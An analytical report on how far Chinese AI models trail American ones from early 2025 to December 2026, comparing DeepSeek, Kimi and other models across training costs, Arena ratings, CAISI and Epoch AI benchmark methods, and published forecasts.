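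OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1, and the full o1 on 5 December, about six weeks before R1. On Epoch AI's broader scale, the first Chinese model to match o1 was the updated R1 of May 2025. DeepSeek was therefore between six weeks and six months behind o1, depending on the choice of tests. OpenAI had also already announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December, which scored 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, though the public could not use it until April.

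### What the $6 million paid for

The best-known number about DeepSeek was the cost of training its model, less than $6 million. The figure came from the technical report on V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months and counted 2.788 million chip-hours in all. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

DeepSeek did not publish a figure for R1's additional training until September 2025, according to CTV News. It was $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same rental rate. Some headlines then presented this as the cost of R1, although The Decoder noted in *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3. The V3 and R1 figures add up to $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was correct for R1 too, if it meant only the final training runs.

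The total excluded earlier research and test runs, as the technical report stated. It also left out salaries and priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. DeepSeek used an early reasoning model from the R1 series to help train the finished version of V3, and the total probably left out the cost of that model too.

People misread DeepSeek's published training cost mainly because they compared it with American companies' total spending on AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in an essay he published within days of the market fall. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which would make DeepSeek's final run perhaps five to ten times cheaper than an American one, not hundreds of times. Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, about 180 times the published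 training cost. He could not confirm those reports, but if they were right, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of an American AI company.

### The market fall of 27 January 2025

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store (O'Brien, *What is DeepSeek?*, 2025). Nvidia's shares closed 16.86 percent lower that day, erasing $589 billion of the company's market value, the largest one-day loss in history (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). Losses across the American market exceeded $1 trillion (Meyer, 2025).

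The fall was weak evidence that China had caught up. Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips investors expect it to sell, and they feared that cheap training would reduce demand. DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier, so the main change that week was that more people had heard of it. Nvidia's shares rose 8.8 percent the next day, regaining a little over two fifths of the loss, and experts told the BBC that investors might have overreacted (*US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock*).

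President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase that commentators had already applied to both countries in 2017. Fortune (2025) reported that some people worried the United States was behind. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at MERICS, thought the episode showed "how much the U.S. was living in a bubble", according to WBHM's *DeepSeek*.

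Others reacted more calmly. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the models impressive but found little evidence that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, suggested that the "missile gap" was a better comparison than Sputnik. American leaders had feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles until satellite photographs gave them reliable numbers in 1961.

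Eric Schmidt changed his mind before the panic. In May 2024 he said that the United States led by "two to three years", according to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*. That estimate was too long, since DeepSeek that month matched GPT-4, which was 14 months old. In November, after DeepSeek had released a preview of R1, Schmidt admitted that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back. A month later he told a Harvard audience that "the U.S. is falling behind". In seven months he went from overestimating the American lead to doubting that it would last, though the gap had changed by less than a year.

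### Amodei's argument about the cost curve

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. The cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling as methods and chips improve, and he guessed that it fell about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models, by a margin equivalent to another factor of two in cost. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as an American model from a year earlier. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 should have cost about $5.6 million, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.

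The conclusion depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. Amodei's own team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives an expected cost of about $13 million, and V3 looks considerably better than the trend. The higher rate is more plausible, because the older estimate left out hardware improvements and predates much of the recent research. Amodei also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price.

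Amodei had an interest in playing down DeepSeek, which competes with Anthropic, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might instead be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be efficient. But Amodei also called V3's engineering innovative, said V3 should have attracted notice a month before R1 did, and wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

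Amodei put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. That gap is longer than the three and a half months between o1-preview and V3 on Epoch AI's scale, partly because Amodei counted from when the companies trained their models. He also gave weight to real-world coding, where he thought Claude was much better than V3.

His prediction that American companies would soon match the fall in costs held up. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost an average of 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

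### The lead in open-weight models

The best evidence that the gap had closed came from public rankings. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini. That ranking adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so R1 did not place first just by writing longer ones. But voters were judging everyday answers, and a model can win their votes without being able to do long or difficult tasks.

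Among open-weight models, China overtook the United States. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that the best Chinese one passed the best American one on the same website in December 2024, when V3 came out. China kept the lead through January 2026. A separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, showed much the same.

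Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads several months later, in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of traffic among the most used open models rose from under 3 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months.

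Lambert and Brand warned that automated systems inflate download counts. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are popular because they run on cheap hardware but are far less capable than frontier models. Downloads are therefore better evidence of use than of capability, and Lambert and Brand found a smaller lead in capability than in use.

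China did lead in open models, but American companies kept their strongest models closed, so the comparison was between China's best models and weaker American ones.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested open and closed models under the same conditions. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model of the three, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

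In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on the 6th, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives these scores, in percent, for it and earlier models. OpenAI made GPT-5 and gpt-oss, and Anthropic made Opus 4. Of these three American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
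|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
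| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

In CAISI's results, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of eight benchmarks, although it was three months newer. The difference averaged about 3 points in maths and in knowledge and science, but 24 points in hacking. American companies had released newer models by the time CAISI published the results, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 12 days after Kimi K2 Thinking. The results do support the claim about open models, since Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

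Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the September results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His description fits the hacking scores, but on MMLU-Pro DeepSeek V3.1 was about one point behind the best American model. CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, and its tests were part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, so the department had a reason to stress the American lead.

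CAISI's results also help explain why R1 had looked so strong. On GPQA, CAISI gave the original R1 72.6 percent, very close to the 71.5 DeepSeek had reported. On SWE-bench Verified it gave R1 only 25.4 percent, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2. On that test, DeepSeek had used a framework that leads the model through fixed steps, whereas CAISI describes its software tasks as "agentic", meaning that the model must decide for itself what to do next. Guo and colleagues had acknowledged that R1 could not use tools and had received little training in software engineering. R1 came close to o1 at answering questions but was much weaker at the kind of independent work that companies increasingly used to compare their models.

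### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

In April 2025 RAND researcher Lennart Heim predicted that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year" while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power. His article, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), put that advantage at roughly tenfold, though its chart gave the United States 77 percent of capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1.

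The first half of the forecast was probably wrong. By the end of the year, no Chinese model had matched o3 on Epoch AI's scale, and Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. But according to State of AI, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed, so Heim could claim success on that measure. He also wrote "likely", and one miss does not make that word unreasonable. The second half was right, and in 2026 JPMorganChase still called hardware the clearest American advantage.

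Heim's reasoning held up better than the date he gave. He explained that even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still build a few strong models. Having fewer chips limits how many companies can build such models, how many experiments they can run and how many people can use them.

Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was getting shorter. The estimate of three to six months was good, since the best Chinese model at that point was still below the five-month-old o1 on Epoch AI's scale. But on the same scale, the gap grew during 2025, the year when many people said it had closed. By the end of December, o3 was more than eight months old and no Chinese model had matched it. Recorded Future also forecast that China was unlikely to surpass the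 United States sustainably by 2030, which cannot be judged yet.

Amodei's forecast about reasoning models held up less well. He described January 2025 as a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good ones because the method was new and cheap, and he expected this to end rapidly as spending rose. But in December CAISI reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight models. He was right only in the narrower sense that none of them had caught up with the American leaders.

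State of AI predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, but this did not happen in 2025. When it last updated its page in 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but none had taken and held first place.

The most quoted forecast of the year came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On 5 November the Financial Times reported that he had said China was "going to win the AI race". Hours later he said in a statement published by Nvidia that China was "nanoseconds behind America". The first remark had no date or measure, so it is too vague to judge. If the second meant that the countries were level, it was wrong about the best models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and CAISI found it behind GPT-5, released three months earlier. Huang also had a commercial reason to make China sound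 close. American export controls kept Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and he was arguing that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

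## 2026: why measurements of the gap disagree

Reports available in 2026 put China's best AI models 2.7 percent, 3 percent, four months, eight months or nine months behind America's. The figures differ because they measure different things. The two percentages come from scales on which a percentage is a poor measure of how far behind a model is. The four months is a lag between open-weight and closed models. The eight months comes from tests that include hacking and unfamiliar programming work, where Chinese models do worst. The nine months is a forecast of what might happen if Chinese developers can no longer learn from American models.

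### The percentages

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index took its figure for the gap from Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

Arena turns votes into ratings much as chess federations turn games into ratings. It looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, assuming that:

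chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

For a lead of 39 points, the power of ten is 0.80, so the American model's chance of winning a vote between the two models is 1 ÷ 1.80, or about 56 percent.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the scale could start anywhere. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would become 8.4 percent. The 56 percent figure is therefore more informative, and it shows that voters only slightly preferred the American model, mostly on everyday questions.

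The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October almost certainly came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the underlying scores from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks scored out of 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

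A LiveBench score of zero means no points at all, so scores can be compared as percentages, but the percentage gap between two high scores will look small. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14 percent more. Both percentages are correct, since one compares points earned and the other compares points lost. The top scores were also close together, and V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, only 2.3 points below first place.

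The fall in the gap from 15 percent to 3 percent is better evidence than the 3 percent alone, because it shows Chinese models catching up in the same ranking within a year. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the leading models had little room left to improve their scores. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea concluded that DeepSeek's model was now comparable to the leading American systems, though he warned that such rankings change.

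### CAISI's eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated its lag in a way that takes the difficulty of each task into account. It assumed that:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability, and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 percent if its capability is one unit higher and 88 percent if it is two units higher. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

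It then put capability on a scale of points. A model with 200 more points than another has three times the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These are the scores, in percent, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
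|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100 | 92 | 97 |
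| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Overall points** | | **1,260** | **999** | **800** |

Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

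Easy tasks make this difference look smaller. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 cannot do more than 5 points better, however capable it is. This is partly why GPT-5.5 leads by only 6 points on GPQA-Diamond but by 34 on PortBench. The two leads are much more similar when measured in odds. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 2.7 times DeepSeek's on GPQA-Diamond and 4.5 times on PortBench.

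The rest of the contrast may be because GPQA-Diamond is public, while PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can train for questions of that kind. SWE-bench Verified is also public, but it makes a better comparison with PortBench because it too tests programming and neither model is near the top of the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds are only 1.5 times DeepSeek's. This suggests that public tests made DeepSeek V4 Pro look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was on unfamiliar work, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained for SWE-bench Verified, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of programming work.

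CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed US models differed by about six months depending on the benchmarks used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, CAISI found that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was around eight months old.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The most obvious objection is that CAISI is part of the US government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that it "likely has its own political agenda". If so, it could pick tests on which a Chinese model did badly, or run the model poorly. To avoid picking tests selectively, CAISI settled on its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. To avoid running the model poorly, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score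 on GPQA-Diamond.

Despite these precautions, the choice of subjects still affects the measured gap. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects and, within each subject, to each benchmark. In the table, hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three maths benchmarks counts for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest make up half of the total. GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 20 points with CAISI's weights, but would lead by 14 if all nine benchmarks counted equally.

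Weighting hacking heavily makes sense for an agency concerned with security. Someone choosing a model to help with mathematics would care more that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests, even though it scored 199 points lower overall. A single capability score can't show that a model is level in one subject and far behind in another. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is unpublished, but publishing it would let developers train for it.

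The Decoder also objected that CAISI showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. The two charts may not conflict. CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag in time, but the gap in points can still grow if the leader starts improving faster. The Artificial Analysis index also stops at 100, which compresses differences near the top.

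DeepSeek's own estimate offers some support for CAISI's. The company put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The estimates from the company and the government agency that tested its model differed by only two to five months, and both placed V4 behind.

### The four months between open and closed models

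Epoch AI reported that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale behind its finding that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The ECI resembles CAISI's method but works with a model's score on a whole benchmark:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

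A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent. Its slope is how sharply scores rise with capability, and a steep slope makes similar models easier to tell apart. This scale is also arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

People can easily mistake the four-month figure for the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The mistake probably matters less than it might, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 was also ahead of the other leading Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, in Epoch AI's spring scores.

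A larger problem is converting scores into months, because the same scores can support three defensible estimates of the lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model that was clearly better, gives a lag of five months. Counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had slightly passed, gives more than eight. Assuming American capability rose steadily between those two releases gives about seven.

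Epoch AI's own figures show how much the estimated lag depends on how scores are converted into months. Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same scores could therefore support an estimate that open-weight models lag by seven or eight months, so the four-month estimate is best treated as the low end.

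### Kimi K3 by several measures

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

Moonshot had chosen those benchmarks itself. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking or the handling of very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the model did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

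The table gives scaling01's estimates of the gap on two broader indexes. The forward-looking rows are estimates of how long after the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview a Chinese model will match it.

| Index and method | Direction | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | Backward | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis, long-run trend | Backward | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | Backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
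| Preliminary ECI, long-run trend | Backward | 6.1 |
| ECI, trends of Moonshot and Zhipu | Forward | 8.6 to 8.8 |
| ECI, trend of all leading Chinese models | Forward | 11 |

Artificial Analysis chooses the benchmark weights in its index, giving 58 percent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, and does not adjust for how hard each benchmark is. Kimi K3 came third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8. It was launched 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 37 days after its Fable 5, which gives the range of 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, and it is probably a good one. It is a weaker guide to general capability, because Kimi K3 does best at coding and agent tasks.

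The ECI covers a wider range of subjects. scaling01 used the first results to estimate Kimi K3's score at 155.5, with a 90 percent chance that the true score lies between 153.9 and 158.2. The lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months accounts for the spacing of American releases but not for the uncertainty in that score. Epoch AI's scores place GPT-5.2, from December 2025, near the low end of the score range and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, near the high end. The lag could therefore be anywhere from about three to seven months.

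If the trends continue, Chinese models will pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. The same writer made both projections in the same week, so quoting only one can make China's prospects look far better or worse. "American models" here mostly means OpenAI's and Anthropic's, since Google had already fallen behind the leading Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index.

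Hacking produced the largest differences. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got credit for every stage they reached. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

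The 32-step attack on a simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

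Axios was therefore wrong that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead, except in building web pages and perhaps some other coding work. But the Artificial Analysis results fit its further point that China can close a gap quickly, even if American companies pull ahead again.

The forward-looking estimates will soon be easier to judge. If their own trends continue, Moonshot should match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026 and Zhipu around 31 December. The trend for leading Chinese models as a group gives a date of 7 March 2027. All three dates depend on Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 estimated at 161 from figures that Anthropic published on its own version of the scale.

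### What unreleased models do to the estimates

Every figure so far counts models from their public launch, but American companies had stronger unreleased models. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on GPT-6 and Opus 5. scaling01 thought that OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-6 by then, and that nobody would have talked about China catching up if GPT-6 had been public.

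Unreleased models affect some measures more than others. Arena and LiveBench compare the best models people can use, so the gap looks smaller than it is when an American company withholds a stronger model. The backward-looking gap is less sensitive. Suppose OpenAI had a secret model in July that would have scored 170 on the ECI. Kimi K3 would still have been about five months behind, because American models had passed its level in February. The secret model would affect this measure only once a Chinese model matched the best public American one, because the measured gap would then be zero even though the secret model was still ahead.

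A forward-looking gap depends heavily on its starting date. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch on 7 April, and Fable 5, which scores almost the same, followed on 9 June. If Moonshot reaches that level on 23 December, the gap will be ten months counted from when Anthropic's staff had the model, eight and a half months from the launch of Mythos Preview, or six and a half months from the launch of Fable 5.

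Chinese companies also delay releasing finished models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which might add about a month to the American lead. That is a guess, but an extra month would matter much more if the gap is one and a half months than if it is eight.

### The position in December 2026

By early December the leading public American models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The July estimates for Kimi K3 predate all three. NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reported that Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8 Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that the company claimed was second only to Fable 5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash followed in September.

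Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it perform like a model with two to three trillion. Zhipu had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, that month, but it fell behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Reports of a nine-month gap appeared in the same week. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) put "up to nine months" in its headline. The figure probably comes from DeepSeek. A day earlier, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek researchers had estimated internally in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they completely lost the ability to distil American models.

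The nine-month figure is therefore one company's forecast about itself, and it depends on a condition that had not yet been fully met. It can't be checked against the models of November 2026. DeepSeek's founder had given a range with a more pessimistic upper end in July, when he put China 6 to 18 months behind, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

Moonshot's plans give some idea of whether nine months is plausible. The Business Times reported that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before, waiting twelve months between launches would add three months to Moonshot's average lag and six months to its maximum lag, which it reaches just before each launch. That would turn a lag of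 three to six months into one of about nine. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other companies released strong models in between.

But the American rule that prompted these worries, in force since 19 November, requires licences for large amounts of computing power abroad and does not cut off all access. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) was therefore cautious, saying that Chinese labs had been "creeping ever closer" and that their progress could now slow.

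The best-supported estimate of China's lag in general capability in the summer of 2026 is about five or six months, based on the ECI. The lag was shorter in everyday coding and longer in hacking. The overall lag may have grown by December, because the American companies had released new models and Zhipu's largest model was late. LiveBench scores from September suggest instead that it was shrinking, though they cover less than the ECI does.

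### American use of Chinese models

American companies use Chinese models widely, including companies that could easily afford American ones. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report saying that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs wanted to keep these models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress how far the models had spread. But The Decoder had also reported that Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese one, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

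This evidence is about products in use, and it is consistent with any of the estimated gaps. A company that needs a model to sort customer messages has no reason to pay for GPT-5.5's additional capabilities. CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

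American use of Chinese models could grow even as the capability gap widens. The Decoder pointed out that the best American models keep getting more expensive, so more buyers may settle for a cheaper model that is good enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he keeps thinking he wants models to be cheaper and faster, but that being smarter still matters most. That may be true for research and difficult programming but not for much of the routine work that companies buy models for.

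Control over the model matters as well as price. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers and train it further on its own data, which it can't do with the best American models. The popularity of Chinese models in the United States is therefore good evidence of China's lead among open-weight models. Their use is hard to measure, because a company that adapts a Chinese model can sell the result under its own name.

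## How Chinese researchers, companies and officials have judged the gap

Chinese developers' estimates of the gap have varied about as much as foreign ones, even though the developers know things that no outside tester can measure, such as how many chips they have left for research. DeepSeek gave two very different estimates in the spring of 2026 alone.

### From the State Council's list to ChatGPT

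Early official and academic assessments were fairly gloomy. The State Council's 2017 plan listed shortages of high-end chips, basic research and top researchers. It was right about the first two, and those shortages mattered a great deal once language models arrived. Being frank was also useful, because a government that wants ministries and provinces to spend money has to tell them what is missing.

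Officials judged the gap worse when they became more confident, as Singer and Sheehan found for the years just before ChatGPT.

The list of weaknesses has changed little since 2017. In October 2026 Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips, fundamental AI architecture and the wider technology ecosystem, according to China Daily. He also wanted more breakthroughs to originate in China. He did not mention a shortage of researchers.

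### "One or two years" in 2024

The best-known Chinese estimate after ChatGPT came from Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, who said Chinese firms were two years behind their US peers in AI development. He was speaking on a podcast, published on 3 April 2024, with the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Le (2024), in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, reported that he also said American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba.

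Tsai's estimate of two years was too long. The best Chinese models at the time were somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which put them about 13 months behind, and DeepSeek matched GPT-4 a month later. Sun (2024), in *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI ‘By Two Years’*, reports that Tsai also thought Chinese companies had enough chips in stock to keep training language models for another year or 18 months. Alibaba was still releasing strong models after that period ended in October 2025. This doesn't prove Tsai wrong, because he didn't predict that training would stop then.

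In spring 2024, while his company 01.AI was raising money, Kai-Fu Lee told Fortune, "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind." He was right that China would trail. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 narrowly passed it on Epoch AI's scale only in April 2026. But "steps" could mean almost any lag. Lee has also given figures, lowering his estimate over the years from three or four years to six months. Three or four years was too high for any date since early 2023, while six months is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured.

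In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged the common view that China was one or two years behind but said "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He said Chinese companies were used to waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications. He thought they had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to do it.

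Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the world leaders. Weaker model designs and training methods might double the requirement, and less efficient use of data might double it again. If the cost of training a model of given quality falls fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic later guessed, a developer that needs four times as much computing power is using methods about a year out of date. At the slower rate Amodei's team had estimated in 2020, the lag would be about 2.7 years. Liang's factor of four was therefore roughly equivalent to the gap of "one or two years" that he considered beside the point.

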